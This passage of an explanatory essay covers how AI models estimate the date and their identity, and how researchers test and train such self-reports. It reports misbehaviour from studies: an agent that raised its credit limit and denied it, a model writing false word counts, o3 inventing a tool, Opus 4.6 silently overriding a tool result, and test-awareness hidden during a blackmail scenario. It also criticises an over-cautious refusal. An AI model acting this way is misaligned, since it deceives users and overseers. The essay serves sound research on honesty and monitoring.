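An estimate with probabilities can't be marked simply right or wrong. A *proper scoring rule* gives each answer a penalty in such a way that a forecaster does best on average by stating its actual probabilities. The Brier score is a common one. It adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each option and what happened, counting 1 for the true option and 0 for the others. For a yes-or-no question with a true probability of q, a forecaster who states p for "yes" can expect a penalty, counting only the "yes" option, of:

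q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on the answer, and the first is smallest when p = q, so exaggerating in either direction raises the expected penalty. If the penalty used the difference without squaring it, a forecaster who is 60% sure could lower their expected penalty by claiming to be 100% sure.

The next table shows scores for four answers to "What year is it?" from a model with a January 2025 cutoff. The third answer is the estimate from the published dates, with 1% moved to 2024 in case the cutoff is wrong. A refusal contains no probabilities, so the last row scores it as an equal chance for each year from 2024 to 2027. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 2. The last column gives the average score over many conversations, assuming the estimate correctly describes how often they fall in each year.

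| Answer | Score if it is 2025 | Score if it is 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% for 2024, 1% for each other year | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.90 |
| 97% for 2026, 1% for each other year | 1.92 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 1% for 2024, 19% for 2025, 68% for 2026, 12% for 2027 | 1.13 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Refusal, scored as 25% for each year | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In 2026, the overconfident answer "2026" scores better than the careful estimate, so a tester who asks only in that year would prefer the wrong model. Running a thousand conversations on the same day doesn't solve this, because they all have the same correct answer. A fair test needs models with different cutoffs and conversations from different points in their deployment. The refusal scores better than the estimate in 2025 but worse on average, because it leaves out what the model could have worked out.

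### Testing with true and forged evidence

Most complaints about Gemini concern true evidence that it rejected. A model could pass a test made only of such cases by accepting everything. Google's prompting guide includes an instruction, meant for assistants that must stick to supplied documents, to treat the context as "the absolute limit of truth". This would produce nearly the same behavior. Given this instruction, Gemini might well accept Karpathy's articles, but it would have the same reason to accept a forged article from 2041.

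The remedy is to include forged evidence and score both kinds. Suppose that a test shows a model pieces of evidence about the date or its own name and asks for the probability that each is genuine. The penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 for genuine, 0 for forged). These four models are invented:

| Probability that the evidence is genuine | Average penalty, all evidence true | Average penalty, half forged |
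|---|---|---|
| Always 99% | 0.0001 | 0.49 |
| Always 1% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% for true evidence, 20% for forged | 0.01 | 0.025 |

The model that accepts every claim ranks first on the one-sided test but ties for last on the two-sided test with the model that rejects every claim. The model that distinguishes true claims from false ones scores far higher than both on the two-sided test.

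If nothing distinguishes a false article from a true one, the best a model can do is give both the same probability. Some cases should therefore include a way to detect the forgery, such as a search tool or a second document that contradicts the first. In other cases there should be nothing to find, and a good model would say that it can't tell rather than invent a flaw.

A tester should also make sure that a model can't tell whether an item is true from how strange it sounds. The sudden suspension of Fable 5 sounds made up but happened, while a forged announcement of a model with the next version number would sound ordinary. A test would reward disbelieving anything strange, the habit that misled Gemini, if all its strange items were false, and gullibility if they were all true.

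Forgeries are far rarer in ordinary use, where nearly every clock is right, than in a test where they make up half the evidence. If only one item in a thousand were forged, the model that always answers 99% would have an average penalty of 0.001, compared with 0.01 for the more discerning model, which gives true evidence only 90%. Testers should therefore report results on true and forged evidence separately. A developer can then weigh them by how often forgeries occur and how much harm they do, which will differ between a chatbot that tells people the date and an agent that can send money.

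## Training models to report accurately on themselves

If a model does badly on such tests, its developer can try to train it to do better. The training requires correct answers, and what the model learns depends largely on where those answers come from. Most simply, the developer can write some of them.

### Facts that a developer supplies

The Marin Community, which includes developers from Stanford and other institutions, has published example conversations about the identity of a model called Marin's Latest MoE. Users ask who trained the model, who maintains it or what name to cite. The questions range from a journalist's formal request to lower-case slang, but the answers hardly vary. The usual answer about who trained the model is "I was trained by the Marin Community."

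In some of the conversations, the user says that the model is Gemini or GLM, and the answer is no, followed by the correct name and maker. Others deal with partial truths. When one user asks whether the model is a repackaged DeepSeek, the answer is that some of its training data was derived from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, but that these sources don't determine its identity. Other answers credit NVIDIA and Ai2 with contributions without naming them as the trainer. These examples are probably useful, because training on other models' answers can lead a model to claim their names. Google DeepMind's work on date confusion also suggests that adding good examples works better than deleting bad ones.

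Each conversation has a label that marks the fact in question as known or unknown. When users ask about the release date, or whether the model is a transformer, the answer is "That information is not known, so I should not guess." Another answer gives the developer's name but lists the organization running this copy as unknown, which is sensible because the developer can't predict who will host the model.

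The answer about transformers is too cautious. Nearly all large language models are transformers, so the model could say that it very probably is one. It could also estimate its release date from its training cutoff and the usual delay between cutoff and release. The examples teach the model which topics to decline, but not how to estimate how likely an answer is. In one example, a user asks the model to separate what it knows about who trained it from what is unknown, and the answer just repeats who trained it.

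A model can answer all these questions correctly without observing anything about itself. If another company trained its own model on the same conversations, that model would also say the Marin Community had trained it. So an answer can be accurate without meeting Lindsey's condition that introspective reports be grounded.

For the same reason, the answer can become outdated. Suppose a company fine-tunes the model on medical questions and sells it under a new name. Unless the new training covers identity, the model may still call itself Marin's Latest MoE and deny the new name when a customer uses it. It may also incorrectly give the Marin Community as its only trainer. Even with the weights unchanged, the word "Latest" could become false if Marin released another model. The company could put the current facts in a system prompt, but the model would then have to accept a correction that looks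 much like the false labels it was trained to reject.

### Confessions about the last answer

A developer can't write down in advance what a model will do in a particular conversation. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train the model to report what it did. After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions anything uncertain or ambiguous.

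OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a confession, an accurate report on whether it had done what was asked. A separate reward model scored only the confession, and that score had no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task therefore loses no reward by admitting it, and earns some for being honest. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, although it hadn't kept to the pattern. In its confession, it marked the sentence-length instruction as not followed.

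Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time on average. This is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so it doesn't directly give the share of violations that the model admitted. If r is the share of answers with a violation, then:

share of violations admitted = 1 − 0.044 / r

The 4.4% is the share of all answers in which the model committed a violation and didn't confess. If half of all answers contained a violation, the model would have confessed in 91% of those cases, but if only a tenth did, it would have confessed in 56%. The figure excludes false confessions, in which the model admits to a violation it didn't commit, so a model that confessed after every answer would score 0%. OpenAI describes confessions as very likely to be accurate and attributes most errors to honest confusion.

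The method doesn't require the judge to know whether the model followed its instructions. OpenAI reasons that a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a false story that would convince the judge. One experiment, which used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions, gives this some support. The model learned to fool the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation.

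The explanation is less convincing where there is little evidence to check. o3 seems to have had no trouble inventing its closed Python interpreter. A judge could have noticed that the transcript contained no tool call. But if the story had been only about the discarded reasoning, both the judge and the model might have had nothing to check it against.

A model also can't confess to a mistake it doesn't recognize, and almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. The method is therefore better suited to lies than to confabulations. The agent that raised its credit limit and then denied doing so had something to confess. But if Gemini 3 thought the year was 2024, it could have honestly confessed to Karpathy only that it had correctly identified his articles as fakes.

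A model could list "I assumed that it is 2024" in the part of the confession about uncertainties, but only if it recognized the year as an assumption. If it didn't, a judge with an equally old training cutoff might not notice the omission.

### Reports on the model's own processing

A model can learn to predict its own answers without observing its own processing. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to answer 500 everyday prompts with randomly assigned words from a list of 50. When the model was then asked questions it hadn't seen in training, such as "What will my first word likely be?", it had learned to predict the assigned words. The paper explains that the model had linked each prompt to a word, so a question about the prompt brought up the same word.

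Researchers can also train self-reports directly. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) compares several attempts. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict their own behavior, which an outsider can also learn about by watching them. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer model to predict what interpretability tools had found in a frozen model. The explainer's answers describe the frozen model's internal states, which may differ from its own.

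Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained models to report a change in their own activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found the same bias towards "yes" that Godet found in Mistral-22B, so they avoided yes-or-no questions. They gave the model ten sentences, injected a concept at one, and trained it to give that sentence's number. They knew the right answer because they chose where to inject.

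To test whether the skill carried over to a question the models had not been trained on, the researchers injected a concept at two sentences with different strengths and asked the models which injection was stronger. The table gives average scores across many layers and injection strengths.

| Model | Finding the sentence (chance 10%), before and after training | Comparing strengths (chance 50%), before and after training |
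|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

All three models improved at the task they had trained on, and the smallest improved by far the most. The two larger models could already find every injection at their best layer and strength, so training mainly widened the range of injections they could find. Training on random vectors instead of concepts helped the smallest model much less, raising its score to only 14.9%.

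The evidence that the skill carried over is weaker. Hahami and colleagues emphasize a variant of the training in which the model also had to name the concept. In that variant, the smallest model's score for comparing strengths rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. But each pair of sentences appeared twice with the strengths swapped, so a model that always chose the first sentence would score 50%. The model may have improved mostly because it stopped favoring the weaker injection.

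However, the same model's score rose from 49.9% to 100% at the best combination of layer and strengths. It had evidently learned to compare some injections, but it must have got many others wrong, since its average was still close to chance.

Injected concepts don't occur in ordinary use, so Geiping chose internal states that do. Many current models are mixtures of experts (the "MoE" in the Marin model's name). Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Geiping trained models to answer questions such as which expert in layer 17 the router ranked highest for the word "cat". The router's choice never appears in the text, but anyone with access to the network can look it up. Geiping calls the ability to report such states *proprioception*, after the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection,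 whose reports are much harder to check.

The right answers came from the same run of the network that the model was learning from. Each training step changes the weights and may change which expert handles "cat", so answers stored in advance would gradually go out of date. The model could then match them only by guessing from the text. Geiping also gave less weight to examples that a lookup table could get right by giving the most common answer for that word and layer.

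The table shows results for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a model with 32 experts per layer, when it answered in ordinary conversation.

| Question about a word in the conversation | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert ranked highest? | 19.0% | 70.5% |
| What was the most likely next token, other than the one that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How uncertain was the prediction of the next token (its *entropy*)? | 21.8% | 53.8% |
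| At which layer did the prediction settle? | 40.2% | 42.1% |
| What share of the routing weight went to the top expert? | 5.6% | 8.4% |

Guessing at random among 32 experts would be right 3.1% of the time on the first question. The model did far better than both chance and the lookup table on that question, but it barely beat the table on the last two. Its skill at answering routing questions generalized to words further back in the conversation, and even to questions about its own earlier routing answers. Models from other families also learned the task, with varying success.

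Geiping doesn't require the model to read the router's decision directly, and the model may not do so. It could have learned to repeat the router's calculation from the same text. In one test, two experts were almost tied, so tiny rounding differences could change which one won even though the text was identical. The model usually named one of the two but could only guess which had won, as expected if it were repeating the calculation. In another test, Geiping forced the router to choose differently. The model still named the new choice more often than chance, except when a random expert replaced the top one, which suggests that it has at least some access to the actual choice.

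Learning to report on routing had little effect on the model's other claims about itself, though it claimed human attributes less often. Similar training might have made Claudius less likely to claim to be wearing a blazer. The model's honesty and truthfulness stayed broadly the same, and it may have become slightly better at recognizing tests.

The question about entropy is the most relevant to stating uncertainty. A model that answers it correctly can report how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, but those probabilities may still be wrong. OLMo2-1B could accurately report that it gives 2023 a 60% probability and still mislead anyone who asked it in 2026 what year it was.

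### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach compares a model's account of itself with its internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models for this at Anthropic. One model turns a list of numbers from inside Claude into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that text alone. The training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately, so the text has to carry information about them. The rebuilt numbers accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The training doesn't reward agreement with what Claude says about itself, so the text can serve as an outside check.

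Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to investigate a case where the model had ignored evidence. A user gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result.

The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to that answer. A separate method for tracing what influences an output also showed that the model relied more on its own result than on the tool's. The translations mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

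Opus 4.6 was right about the sum and had good reason to distrust the tool. But the user would naturally assume the number came from the tool. Gemini 3 at least told Karpathy that it was rejecting his articles.

The translations can also suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so. In a staged test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one translation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and in both the user was discussing how to design tests.

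The translations also contain made-up claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

The translating model starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it may share that model's assumptions. One translation of Opus 4.6's activity refers to a "2024-era AI assistant", although Opus 4.6 didn't exist in 2024. The phrase might reflect an outdated assumption in Opus 4.6, or the translator might have added it.

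An experiment could help settle this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited some translations, turned the original and edited versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in translations about how a task scored even numbers, Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often. Researchers could similarly change "2024" to "2026" and see whether the model became more likely to accept recent news. A negative result would be hard to interpret because a similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

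In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains that Anthropic has a growing need for such tools because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, a model could doubt the date without leaving the kind of trace Kaufman read. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate model activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

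### Training for uncertainty about date and origin

None of these studies trained a model to give probabilities for its own date or origin and then tested whether those probabilities were calibrated, and no other published study appears to have done so. Researchers have trained models to state calibrated confidence, but Geiping notes that most of this work scores the confidence against whether an answer is correct.

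Applying that method to the date is difficult because training happens before release. If a developer trains a model during 2026 by asking it for the year and rewarding the right answer, the model will learn to say 2026 with great confidence, and may still say it in 2028. Instead, the developer could draw a different "true" date for each training example from the period in which people are likely to use the model, estimated roughly from published release and retirement dates. The model would then score best by spreading its probability over that period.

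Training a model to report who trained it is a different problem, because the right answer is the same in every training example. The model would soon learn to name its maker with nearly 100% confidence, and it could stay just as confident after another company modified and renamed it. To teach it some doubt, the developer would need to include modified and renamed copies of the model in the training, with the correct answer for each.
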